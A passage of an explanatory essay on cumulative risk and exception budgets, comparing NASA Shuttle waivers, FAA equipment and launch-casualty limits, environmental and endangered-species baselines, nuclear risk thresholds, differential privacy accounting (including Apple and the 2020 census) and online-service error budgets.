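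The board recommended both independent review and adding up risk, which are separate remedies. A reviewer with no stake in the schedule is less likely to accept a weak argument, but can still approve 3,000 waivers one at a time without seeing the combined risk. A good running total would show a programme manager that risk, but the manager would still have a reason to understate it.

NASA set up the new authority under its chief engineer and gave it control of the Shuttle's waivers. A task group monitoring the changes judged that this met the intent of the board's recommendation, according to SpaceRef. Some reviewers of the return to flight were more critical of how NASA had chosen its safety work. In another SpaceRef report, they wrote that NASA already had a list of hardware risks but had accepted the board's recommendations without checking them against that list, so it didn't know which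 fixes would reduce the overall risk most for the money.

### NASA's rules on combined risk

In July 2003 NASA issued a rule for new crewed spacecraft that comes much closer to a cumulative risk budget. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes it, each programme must set an acceptable probability that its crews return safely over all the missions it plans to fly. A 99% chance of a safe return might be acceptable for a single mission beyond Earth orbit. For a spacecraft making a hundred flights close to Earth, NASA expected about 99.99% per flight. The chance that the crew returns safely from all hundred flights is then 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99.0%, so the two programmes have almost the same chance of losing a crew.

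Counting risk over the life of a programme rather than per flight can change a design decision. The board gives the example of an escape system, which makes each flight safer but adds weight, so the spacecraft may carry less cargo and have to fly more often. Suppose the system cuts the risk to the crew from 1 in 1,000 per flight to 1 in 1,200, but the programme needs 130 flights instead of 100. The total risk rises from about 9.5% to 10.3%.

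NASA has since divided technical authority among engineering, safety, and health and medical officials, who work outside the programmes' chain of command. Its 2022 risk management rules, NPR 8000.4C, define aggregate risk as the cumulative risk to a goal from all significant contributors. When a decision puts people in danger, the relevant technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and those who will bear it, or their representatives, must consent. These rules go well beyond the Shuttle's old system by requiring managers to consider combined risk. But they don't count each waiver against a fixed limit, so a manager can still conclude that the total risk has risen and accept it.

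Risk can also accumulate in a mission plan that has no waivers. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has raised this concern about Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, because the original plan for the first landing required many untried operations. Moving some of these operations to earlier test flights lets engineers fix problems before the landing, although the test flights have risks of their own.

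### Repair intervals on airliners

Airlines have a more routine way to handle safety exceptions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master list for each type of aircraft of the equipment that may be broken when it takes off. Each airline bases its own minimum equipment list on this, and can make it stricter but not looser. Every entry states the conditions for flying and how soon the airline must make the repair. Most fall into one of four categories:

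| Category | Time allowed for the repair |
|---|---|
| A | As stated in the entry |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

For the last three categories, the count excludes the day someone finds the fault. Some airlines have permission to extend the intervals in categories B and C, but a deferred repair can't go 15 years without review, as a Shuttle waiver could. By the deadline, the airline must repair the equipment, justify an extension or ground the aircraft.

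The lists explicitly forbid some dangerous combinations of failures. A typical entry lets a twin-engined jet fly with one of its two engine-driven generators broken only if the generator on its auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail, works and runs throughout the flight. Like the ban on calculated deadlines when both halves of a reactor's safety system are broken, this rule needs no risk estimate.

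No list can cover every combination of faults, so the FAA also requires airlines to consider how several broken items might affect each other and the crew's workload. A captain can also refuse an aircraft that the list would allow. A broken autopilot or a faulty display may be acceptable on a clear day, but both together could be too much for the crew on a long night flight through storms. These decisions depend on judgment, but a captain has only a few open faults to consider, whereas a Shuttle manager had hundreds.

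An airline's deadlines limit how long each exception lasts, but not the total time over a year. If a category C part breaks again a week after its repair, the airline gets another ten days. The deadlines also don't shorten automatically when something else fails, as the calculated repair deadlines at nuclear plants do. They suit airliners because mechanics can make most repairs within days and airlines have long experience of flying with each fault. A Shuttle part that NASA would have had to redesign couldn't be fixed within days, and NASA didn't have long experience of flying with the fault.

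### Casualty limits for launches

The FAA does use numerical limits when it licenses commercial rocket launches. Under Part 450 of its regulations, adopted in 2020, the expected number of casualties among the general public may not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or 1 per 10,000 launches. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites have separate limits. The operator calculates the expected number of casualties by multiplying the probability of each possible accident by the number of people it would kill or seriously injure, then adding up the results. No individual member of the public may face more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty in a launch. Returns from orbit have separate limits of the same size.

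Within one launch, the limit works as a small cumulative budget. Until 2016 the FAA had separate limits of 30 in a million each for falling debris, toxic gas and blast waves, so a launch could meet all three with a total risk of 90 in a million. The FAA then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million on their combined risk. This allowed slightly more risk overall and let an operator with almost no toxic risk use more of the allowance for debris.

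The Shuttle's returns to Earth show why such a calculation is worth making. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no documented effort by NASA to assess the risk to the public from these returns before the accident. A study for the board estimated that Columbia's break-up had a 9% to 24% chance of seriously injuring at least one person on the ground, even though the debris fell on a thinly populated area. With one break-up in 112 returns, that is 8 to 21 chances in 10,000 per return, at least eight times the FAA's present limit. One accident is too few for a good estimate, but the result suggests the Shuttle might have had trouble meeting the standard that commercial operators now face.

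Part 450 limits the risk of each launch but not the total risk for a year. If every launch complied but posed the maximum risk allowed, a hundred launches a year would cause one casualty per century on average, and a thousand would cause one every ten years. For someone living beside a launch site, a hundred launches a year at the individual limit would add up to a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death or serious injury. Most launches should pose less risk than this, so the true total is probably lower, but it can keep rising with the number of launches unless the FAA tightens the limit for each launch or adds an annual one.

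## Baselines, resets and credits

An annual cap on launch risk could be strict or almost meaningless, depending on what baseline the risk is measured against, when the allowance resets, and whether safety improvements restore some of it.

Suppose a system has an accident risk of 100 in a million per year, and a rule says that exceptions may raise it by at most 5%. If the 5% applies to the risk in a fixed year, the limit stays at 105. If it applies to last year's risk, the limit is also 105 after one year, but it rises to 110 after two, 198 after 14 and 432 after 30, so an organisation could quadruple its risk without breaking the rule.

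Reviewers still have to measure each new exception from the system's current state, as with the two missing backups, but they can do this without losing sight of the starting point. If R₀ is the original risk and exception i changes the risk from Rᵢ₋₁ to Rᵢ, then

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

If each increase in risk is measured from the previous baseline, the increases add up to the total change since the start. A ledger that keeps every increase therefore preserves that total, which is lost only if someone clears the ledger each time the baseline moves.

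### A fixed allowance for air pollution

In 1977 the US Congress set up a fixed baseline for places where the air was already cleaner than national standards required. The first complete permit application from a large new source of pollution sets the baseline for an area, although construction at large plants counts from an earlier national date. Pollution may then rise above the baseline by no more than a set amount, called an increment. For fine particles, the yearly average may rise by 4 micrograms per cubic metre in most places, but by only 1 in large national parks and wilderness areas.

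Suppose an area starts at 4 micrograms. A power station adds 2.5 and a cement works adds 1, which leaves 0.5 of the increment where their smoke overlaps. A factory that would add 1 more there must cut its emissions or arrange a cut elsewhere. If the baseline moved up after each permit, all three would pass, and so would later applicants until the area reached the national standard.

The fixed baseline has its own weaknesses. Pollution from before the baseline date doesn't count, so an area that started out dirtier stays dirtier. The increment also tends to go to whoever applies first, which can shut out a better project later.

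### Approved harm in the baseline

Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency usually has to consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service (or the National Marine Fisheries Service, for most marine species) before it builds, funds or licenses something that may harm a protected species. The service consulted writes an opinion on whether the project is likely to jeopardise the species' survival. It also estimates the project's "take", which covers killing, harming, harassing and capturing animals.

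Each opinion starts from an environmental baseline, the condition of the species in the project area. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025), a proposed revision of the consultation rules, includes in this baseline the expected effects of federal projects that have already been through formal consultation. Harm the Service has accepted in earlier opinions is therefore part of the starting point for later ones.

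The Service still has to consider the baseline. Losing 50 animals is a greater threat to a population of 600 than to one of 1,000, so reviewers should be more willing to object when the baseline is worse. But consultation sets no fixed limit on the combined losses from all projects. Suppose 20 projects each take 2% of the remaining animals, and the population doesn't recover between them. A population of 1,000 falls to 668, although no project takes more than 20 animals. A fixed allowance of 100 animals would have stopped the sixth project.

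The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether the Service knew the total take. Its report *Endangered Species Act* (2009) found a formal system for adding up take for only 3 of the 497 protected species in 11 western states. Biologists kept informal tallies for seven more. Lawsuits had prompted the databases for the northern spotted owl and the bull trout. In the bull trout case, opponents of a mine argued that if every opinion accepted a little damage, the result would be "death by a thousand pinpricks". A court threw out the Service's opinion in 2005 because the Service had not properly considered the other projects it had approved.

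The Service also often didn't know what had happened after an approval. Monitoring reports were due in 64 consultation files, and biologists could not account for all the reports in 40 of them. Staff told GAO that the Service measured their performance by how many consultations they finished on time, which gave them little reason to chase reports. Starting in 1992, one agency had to report every year on how grazing affected an endangered plant, but it failed to do so consistently. By the time it sent a report in 2007, a population that had once numbered more than 1,400 plants was gone.

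The missing reports could make the total too high as well as too low. Agencies sometimes asked for permission to do more than they needed, and some approved projects never went ahead. In one forest, the Service approved four timber sales in five years and two were later cancelled, but a ledger of approvals alone would have included all four.

GAO now lists both of its recommendations, to track monitoring reports and to track cumulative take, as implemented, but the evidence for the second is weak. GAO closed it because IPaC, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's online system, "is being developed" in a way that will allow such tracking. The Service's *ESA Section 7 Consultation*, a guide updated in August 2026, describes IPaC as a project planning tool that helps agencies find out which species may be present and prepare their documents, and does not mention a running total of take.

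In its March 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found four provisions of the consultation rules unlawful but left the definition of the moving baseline in place, according to the National Law Review's *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (2026). The government has appealed.

### Limits that tighten as a plant gets safer

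A moving baseline can also make a limit too strict. Some nuclear plants set their warning levels as multiples of baseline risk, so the levels fall when the baseline falls. In Weglian's example, yellow begins at twice the baseline, orange at ten times and red at twenty times. Operators never enter red voluntarily.

Suppose a plant has a baseline core damage frequency of 10 in a million per year, and taking a certain pump out for maintenance adds 150 in a million. The total of 160 is 16 times the baseline, so the plant is in orange and the work can go ahead with precautions. The owner then halves the baseline to 5 by improving another system. The same maintenance now brings the total to 155, which is slightly lower than before but 31 times the new baseline, so the owner can no longer choose to do it. If the owner had instead let the baseline double to 20, the total of 170 would be only 8.5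 times the baseline, and the plant would be in yellow.

Weglian describes a remedy that derives the warning level from accumulated risk. Yellow could begin at the rate that would add 1 in a million to the probability of core damage in seven days. That rate is 52 in a million per year above the baseline, whether the baseline is 5, 10 or 20 in a million per year.

A limit tied to a fixed year can become too loose after an improvement. If a redesign cuts the risk of a system from 100 to 40 but the limit stays at 105, the organisation can add 65 in new exceptions and cancel the whole improvement. It could prevent this by lowering the baseline after each improvement and never raising it. But managers who expect to lose all the room they create may put off improvements, so it may be better to let them keep part of it. When the organisation replaces the system, for example by upgrading to a new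 AI model, the old baseline may no longer describe anything in use.

### Three ways to refill the same allowance

The rule for refilling a budget can matter as much as its size. Suppose an organisation has a budget of 10 points and charges each exception in full on the day it starts. It receives five requests, each for an exception lasting one calendar month. The organisation could refill the budget every January, count only the charges from the past 12 months, or return an exception's points when it ends.

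| Request | In force | Points | Calendar year | Rolling 12 months | Refill on closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | From March of year 1, with no end | 4 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| B | November to December of year 1 | 5 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| C | January to February of year 2 | 6 | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| D | February to April of year 2 | 3 | Approved | Refused | Refused |
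| E | April to May of year 2 | 5 | Refused | Approved | Approved |

Under the calendar rule, B, C and D start within four months and use 14 points between them. In February, A, C and D are all in force, for a total of 13 points. The organisation has kept to its limit of 10 in each calendar year, but this does not keep the total to 10 at any one time or in any 12-month period. In the worst case, the organisation could use its full allowance in the last week of December and again in the first week of January. Teams may also rush to use any remaining points before the year ends.

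The rolling window prevents this bunching. In January, A and B still account for 9 points, so neither C nor D fits. By April, A's charge is more than 12 months old and E fits exactly. But A is still in force and adding risk, which the budget no longer counts because A was charged only at the start. To keep counting it, the organisation would have to charge A again for each further period.

If points are returned when an exception closes, A counts against the budget for as long as it lasts. B's points come back at the end of December, and C then brings the total to exactly 10, so D has to wait. This rule allows the most approvals, 20 points in total, but never more than 10 in force at once. It gives teams a reason to end exceptions promptly. Like any cap on exceptions in force, it doesn't limit the total risk taken over time.

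Refilling the budget when an exception closes therefore suits dangers that arise from exceptions combining, while a rolling window suits a commitment to limit total risk over time. An organisation can also apply two limits at once. For example, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts of radiation a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year. A worker who receives 50 in one year can receive only 50 more over the other four.

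Frequent resets weaken a cap on accumulated risk. Under the weekly reset that Weglian mentions, a plant could add 0.9 in a million every week without reaching the first warning level of 1 in a million. Over a year, that adds up to 47 in a million, almost five times the red line. A daily reset, such as the one in Apple's system for collecting private data, can hide even more. If the gauge instead resets whenever risk falls close to the baseline, a plant could add 9 in a million, restore all its equipment for an hour and start again from zero.

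### Paying for an exception with an improvement

If an organisation adds 2 units of risk with an exception and removes 3 with an improvement, the system is safer than before. Crediting the improvement seems reasonable and gives teams a reason to look for others. But the added risk is often much more certain than the reduction.

Suppose an exception at a nuclear plant adds 2 in a million per year to the core damage frequency, a figure based on good records of pump failures. To offset this, the owner proposes to strengthen some supports against earthquakes. Engineers think this is equally likely to remove 6 in a million per year or nothing. On average the trade lowers the frequency by 1 in a million per year, but it has a 50% chance of raising it by 2 in a million.

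The NRC's guide for permanent changes rules out this kind of trade. An owner may combine several changes in one request, but should not offset an increase in risk from more likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a reduction in risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes, even if both involve the same safety function. The combination shouldn't create any significant new way for an accident to happen. If the owner later wants to alter one part of the package, for example by removing an improvement it took credit for, it must check whether the rest is still acceptable.

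Another safeguard is to require more than a one-for-one offset. In parts of the United States that fail the national standard for ozone, a large new plant must obtain emission cuts of 1.1 to 1.5 tons from other sources for each ton it will emit, depending on how bad the smog is. The cuts must be enforceable and in effect by the time the plant starts operating. If each offset either works fully or fails completely, a ratio of 1.5 breaks even on average when two-thirds of them work, but it doesn't help the people who live near one that fails.

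Promises are an even weaker basis for credit. A 2019 rule on endangered species let the Service give credit for protective measures in a project plan without further proof that the agency was bound to carry them out. The California court struck down this provision, among others, in March 2026. According to the National Law Review, earlier rulings had required such measures to be binding or otherwise reasonably certain to happen.

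Even a measure that an agency carries out may not work. GAO describes a fence that the Service required around a project to keep out a protected species. A Service manager thought the animals could probably climb over it, but nobody had monitoring reports to settle the question. Monitoring can also show that a measure is stricter than necessary. Another project had to dig up and relocate every burrow within half a mile, and the Service later reduced that distance because reports showed a shorter one was enough.

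The safest rule is to count an exception against the budget when it starts and to credit an improvement only once it is working. Suppose an exception adds 0.5 units of risk a month from March, and an upgrade that removes 0.5 a month arrives in September. The two balance from then on, but the organisation has already taken on 3 units of extra risk. The upgrade also shouldn't be credited if the organisation was going to install it anyway, because the exception would then cancel a safety gain that people would have had without it.

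The location of an offset also matters. Rules from 2024 allowed the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to require measures outside a project's area to offset harm that could not feasibly be avoided or reduced inside it. In November 2025 the Service proposed to delete these provisions. An offset elsewhere may help the species as a whole, but it does nothing for the local population. Similarly, an extra backup at one plant does not protect the neighbours of another.

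### Splitting an exception

A ledger removes most of the advantage of splitting a large exception into small ones, because ten charges of 1 point use as much of the allowance as one charge of 10. But splitting still works if the ledger omits small charges. For example, if reviewers round each charge to the nearest whole point, 20 exceptions of 0.4 points each add zero to the recorded total instead of 8.

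Under American air pollution rules, a change at an existing large plant can require a full federal review if it adds 40 tons or more of sulphur dioxide a year, so an owner might present a 60-ton expansion as two 30-ton projects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats changes as one project if they are substantially related. It presumes that changes three or more years apart are not, so an owner could get around the rule by spacing projects that far apart.

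The increment is a better defence, because small increases after the baseline date use it up whether or not they need a full review. Even so, EPA guidance allows regulators to disregard a source's contribution to a breach if it is small enough. An organisation that doesn't want to assess every trivial exception could set aside part of its allowance for them, say 2 points out of 10, and deduct a standard amount for each one. Teams could then get small exceptions quickly until the 2 points ran out.

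Teams can also split an exception over time. A team that needs 60 days may ask for ten and renew five times, and each renewal will look short. The ledger should link renewals to the original entry and add up the days. The calculated repair deadlines at nuclear plants work similarly, since a second failure doesn't restart the clock.

### When a temporary exception becomes the rule

The most complete way to remove an exception from the ledger is to change the rule it departs from. Suppose the managers in the example with five requests decide in June that exception A is now normal practice. Under the rule that refills the allowance on closure, A's 4 points become available again, although the system has not changed. If they do the same with two more 4-point exceptions, the organisation can run 22 points of risk under a cap of 10. Palo Verde's repair limit changed this way when it went from 72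 hours to ten days.

A practice may also have been in the baseline all along. Federal dams on the Columbia River harm protected salmon, but the National Marine Fisheries Service issued an opinion that treated the dams' general operation as part of the baseline and assessed only proposed changes to it. In March 2026 a federal court in Oregon rejected this approach, according to Nossaman LLP's *Endangered Species Act Evolving* (2026). The court held that the baseline includes only operations the agencies have no discretion to change, and that the rest must be assessed as effects. The case is on appeal. Any risk ledger can use the same distinction and count the risk of a practice that managers could still stop, rather than include it in the baseline.

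Changing a rule permanently can be right, especially if experience shows that the rule was too strict. But the people who set the cap should make that decision, and the ledger should carry the added risk over to a separate total measured from the original baseline. Air regulations are stricter about some temporary increases in pollution. A state may exclude them from the increment, normally for no more than two years, but it cannot renew the exclusion, and emissions must return to their earlier level when it ends.

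Changing a definition can have the same effect as changing a rule. In July 2026 the government published a final rule (Federal Register, 2026) removing the definition of "harm" from its endangered species regulations, effective 14 September. The old definition included damage to habitat that killed or injured animals, for instance by preventing them from breeding. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition* (2026) explains that the agencies will no longer treat habitat damage alone as take. The spotted owl database measured take partly in acres of nesting and feeding habitat. Consultations must still consider damage to critical habitat, but a tally of take under the new interpretation could fall sharply even if loggers cut as many trees as before. The Service would need to keep tallies under both interpretations for a few years to tell a change of definition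 from a real improvement.

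## Privacy loss and service outages as budgets that can be checked

Most of the ledgers described so far add up estimates of rare accidents, and years without an accident do little to confirm or refute them. Two other fields have budgets whose entries are easier to check. Organisations that publish statistics about people can prove an upper limit on how much each release reveals, and companies that run online services can measure their downtime.

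### Measuring privacy loss

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing information about a group without revealing much about any member. The publisher adds random noise, so that the results would look much the same if one person's record were different. A method M meets the standard with loss parameter ε if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S,

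P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

Changing one person's record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0, the results reveal nothing about anyone. If ε is 0.1, a result can become about 10.5% more likely, and if ε is 1, about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a survey app asks people whether they have ever stolen from an employer. The app reports each person's true answer 52.5% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, which gives an ε of 0.1. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that someone had stolen should raise that to only 52.5% after seeing a "yes". With thousands of participants, the survey can still estimate how common theft is, because the noise averages out.

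Suppose the app reports on the same person ten times, with fresh noise each time. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining privacy losses, the values of ε add up, so ten reports at ε = 0.1 each have a total privacy loss of at most 1. The loss reaches that limit when all ten reports are the same. For example, ten "yes" reports should raise the observer's suspicion from 50% to 73%.

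This total is an upper limit, like the sum of accident probabilities. But privacy losses are easier to work with than accident risks, which can depend on which other exceptions are in force. An answer with an ε of 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the total, whatever the observer already knows, because the definition of differential privacy covers every possible dataset.

### What advanced composition saves

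Ten identical reports are unlikely. Even if the person really is a thief, it happens only about once in 630 tries. If seven reports are "yes" and three are "no", the noes cancel three of the yeses, and the suspicion rises only to 60%. The advanced composition theorem uses this cancellation to get a lower total for a long series of answers. In exchange, it allows a small probability δ that the loss is greater than the stated total. For k answers that each cost ε,

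total loss = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in a million, the two rules give these totals:

| Answers | ε of each | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.26 |

When ε is small, the main term of the advanced bound grows with the square root of the number of answers. The bound is higher than the simple sum for ten answers but 16 times lower for 10,000. This reduction isn't available for a ledger of accident risks, because one exception's chance of causing an accident doesn't cancel another's.

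### Filters for a requester who adapts

The advanced theorem lets an analyst choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but the number of questions and the ε of each must be fixed in advance. In practice, analysts ask more questions when the first results are confusing, and may use a larger ε to get a more precise answer when they find something interesting.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, studied the case where the analyst can choose each question and its ε during the analysis. A privacy filter cuts off access to the data before the total privacy loss exceeds a preset cap. In the simplest version, the analyst proposes a question and a value of ε, and the filter adds that value to those of all the earlier answers. If the sum is within the cap, the analyst gets an answer, and otherwise the session ends.

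Rogers and colleagues proved that this filter works against every strategy. The privacy loss of a whole session is the sum of the losses from each answer, given the answers before it. Each loss is at most the ε that the filter charged for that answer, whatever came earlier. Since the filter keeps the total charge within the cap in every session, the analyst can't exceed the cap by choosing questions cleverly. No other budget described so far comes with a proof that it holds against a requester who adapts.

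The proof does not work for every way of adding up privacy losses. Rogers and colleagues showed that an analyst can't simply put the values of ε from a finished session into the advanced formula. In the survey example, an observer could keep asking until "yes" was well ahead of "no" and then stop. Sessions stopped this way would lack the cancellation that the formula relies on.

They found a valid filter that grows at the same rate as the advanced bound but has larger constants. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of this penalty. Their filter lets the analyst continue as long as

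√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σεᵢ²) + ½Σεᵢ² ≤ cap

With overall privacy loss capped at an ε of 1 and δ set to one in a million, an analyst can ask 349 questions at an ε of 0.01 each, compared with 100 if the filter simply adds the ε values. The analyst can also change ε partway through, for example by asking 100 questions at 0.01 and then up to nine more at 0.05.

Rogers and colleagues also studied privacy odometers, which show an upper limit on the loss so far without a preset cap. They proved that this limit must in some cases be slightly higher than a filter with a preset cap would need, because an odometer's reading has to be valid at every moment when the analyst might stop.

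Two papers from February 2026 clarify which measures of privacy loss allow a filter. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) confirms that adding values of ε works even when the analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) considers a more detailed measure that describes privacy loss with a curve instead of one number. This extra detail can make a budget less reliable, because the obvious filter for that measure can fail after only two questions if the analyst chooses the second to suit the first answer.

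### Apple's daily allowance

The proof also depends on the cap staying fixed. In 2016 Apple began using differential privacy to collect data from people's devices, such as which emoji they typed. Each device adds noise to the data before sending it. Apple had not explained how its software managed the privacy budget, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered it in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*.

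Each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2, and the system kept a separate balance for each type of data. Sending a record reduced the balance by one, even for new words, which cost 2 in ε. So the ledger counted records and did not weigh them. Once a day, the system added a fixed amount to each balance. For the four types of data that Apple had announced, the daily allowances came to this:

| Type of data | Records per day | ε of each | Loss per day |
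|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 16 a day, or 5,840 a year. The actual maximum on the Mac was 6 a day because links into apps did not yet work there, and it was 14 a day on the iPhone software the researchers examined. Neither system had a lifetime limit.

Unused allowance carried over, so this daily reset was a top-up. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days would build up a balance of 20. If that person then typed emoji in ten languages, the device could send ten records that day and ten more the next.

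Resetting a risk budget is riskier for privacy than for a reactor, because a reactor's extra risk ends when the repair is done. A released answer remains available, and an observer can combine it with answers released years later. It is in effect a permanent exception, so the budget should never refill while that answer still describes the same fact.

According to 9to5Mac, Apple disputed the total because adding the values together assumed it could link different types of data, which it said it did not do. It also said that it did not build profiles of people over time and that it discarded identifying details such as IP addresses. The researchers replied that differential privacy should protect users even if they don't trust the company.

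Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave the example of someone with a rare illness. With an ε of 14, one day's data could raise the probability of the illness from one in a million to about 50%, and a second day's could make it almost certain. But most of that 14 came from links into apps. The Mac settings that Tang and colleagues found allowed only two health records a week, each with an ε of 1, so health data alone would take seven weeks to reach 14. Records of the same type do add up over time, however, when they reveal something lasting, such as the languages a person uses.

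Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* later published some of the numbers. It describes the aim as protecting a user's activity "in a given time period", and a daily allowance suits that aim if the period is a single day. It gives an ε of 4 for emoji, with one record a day, and says Apple keeps the data for at most 18 months, but it sets no lifetime limit on privacy loss. A more recent Apple post about its AI features says the company still uses differential privacy, but gives neither an ε nor a total.

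### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau was much more open about how it used differential privacy to protect the 2020 census results. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) explains that the system tracked the cumulative privacy loss from all published products. The Bureau released the code and settings so outsiders could check them.

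A committee, rather than the mathematics, determined the size of the budget after consulting people who use the data, and the budget grew before publication. According to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), the first four trial releases had an ε of 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing. The April 2021 trial raised these to 10.3 and 1.9. In June, after users asked for more accurate figures on small places, tribal areas and race, the Census Bureau (2021) set them at 17.14 and 2.47, a total of 19.61, for the data that states use to draw voting districts.

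The limit on what an observer can learn depends on e^ε, so this increase from 4.5 to 19.61 raises that limit by a factor of more than three million. Pressure does not fully explain the increase, because the Bureau had said that the early trials used a much lower budget than it expected to use in the final version. It also refused some requests, such as nearly perfect accuracy for individual blocks. But a proof that privacy loss stays within a budget guarantees little privacy if the budget is very large.

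Later research found that the Bureau had overstated the privacy loss from its 2020 census data. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (2024) proved that the census had used only 86% to 92% of the stated budget at each of eight geographic levels. For states, it lowered the upper limit on ε from 11.07 to 10.13. The Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) reports that a better proof halved the privacy loss counted for one set of detailed tables, from 19.776 to 9.888 in the Bureau's unit, without changing the published data. Both corrections were downward because the original figures were proven upper limits.

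The Census Bureau can't keep the same kind of privacy-loss budget for the next census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the use of random noise in new statistical products, prioritizing the accuracy of published figures. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that it will instead make data less detailed, for instance by rounding, or withhold some of it as a last resort. The 2020 results are unaffected.

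Rounding can protect people, but it gives no finite ε. Suppose an agency rounds a block's population to the nearest ten, and an observer knows of 14 residents. A published figure of 10 means there is no fifteenth resident, and a figure of 20 means there is at least one more, so one person's presence can change the result with certainty. The Bureau can still assess the risk from each table, but it needs another way to measure how much all the tables reveal together.

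### Error budgets for online services

Online services use a budget that counts failures that have already happened. Google's engineers set a target for how reliably a service should work, called a service level objective, and call the permitted shortfall an error budget. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, which is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes. GitLab, which hosts software projects, uses a stricter example in its handbook page *Engineering Error Budgets*, where a target of 99.95% over 28 days allows 20.16 minutes.

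The target is deliberately below 100%. Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a talk by Google staff, argues that each further improvement costs much more than the last and users hardly notice it. The budget also settles a recurring dispute between developers who want to release new features and engineers who have to keep the service running.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows how an error budget works for an imaginary game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors. If errors exceed that number, the team stops all releases except security fixes and urgent repairs until the game is back within its target. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and give at least one remedy the highest priority. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

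Stopping releases is a sensible penalty because changes cause about 70% of outages, by Thurgood's estimate. It would help much less for a service whose outages came mostly from power cuts.

Even measured failures require some judgment. Under Thurgood's policy, a team must work on reliability if its own bug used up the budget, but it may keep developing features if a company-wide network fault was to blame. The policy also covers cases where monitoring missed errors that users experienced or counted errors that affected nobody.

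The freeze can also be hard to enforce. With a 30-day rolling window, an outage that uses the whole budget in one day stops releases for a month. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that this "may not be acceptable" in practice and suggests that teams at least release much less often. The freeze lasts the same 30 days whether the service was down for 44 minutes or ten hours.

### Failures must be frequent and bearable

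A game that should have 1,000 errors in four weeks but is twice as unreliable as planned will have about 2,000. The team will notice within days, and nobody will be harmed much. At a reactor, a count of actual accidents would probably stay at zero for decades, and the first accident would be a disaster.

The same weakness appears in online services when failures are rare but large. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing a ten-hour outage, and a team makes ten releases a month. The expected downtime is 60 minutes a month, well over the budget of 43.2 minutes. But about 90% of months will pass without an outage, and in those months the ledger will show the whole budget as available. If the team responds to these lucky months by releasing more often, its expected downtime will rise even further above the budget.

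An error budget therefore can't replace an estimate of the risk of a rare disaster. It can show whether minor failures are becoming more common, and an increase may be an early warning if minor and serious failures have the same causes.

### When an allowance becomes an entitlement

Google's approach lets teams use their remaining budget. The abstract of DevOpsDays' *Using SLOs and Error Budgets to Optimize for Reliability, Cost, and Release* describes engineers as free to "spend" it on moving fast. This is reasonable for a service whose users barely notice a few minutes of downtime. A team that never uses its budget may be testing too cautiously and delaying features that people want.

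The same message is dangerous when the budget covers harm to other people. Extra risk still makes a plant's neighbours worse off, even if the plant is under its limit. Managers who treat the limit as a target will approve weak requests because there is room for them, and will use up the margin that protects against errors in the estimates. A team that aims to use its whole budget will exceed it about half the time by chance.

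Apple's top-ups made this worse because unused allowance carried over. A person who had revealed nothing for 20 days did not keep the extra privacy, because the device could use the saved allowance later. For safety exceptions, unused allowance should lapse at the end of each period, and every request should still need a good reason. The budget would then limit what reviewers may approve without becoming a target.

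It is unclear how often people treat a budget as an entitlement. Apple did raise its own allowance. The daily number of new words doubled between two versions of its Mac software, and a test version of its next iPhone software permitted at least 29 more units of privacy loss per day. But these increases don't show that teams use up an allowance because they have one.

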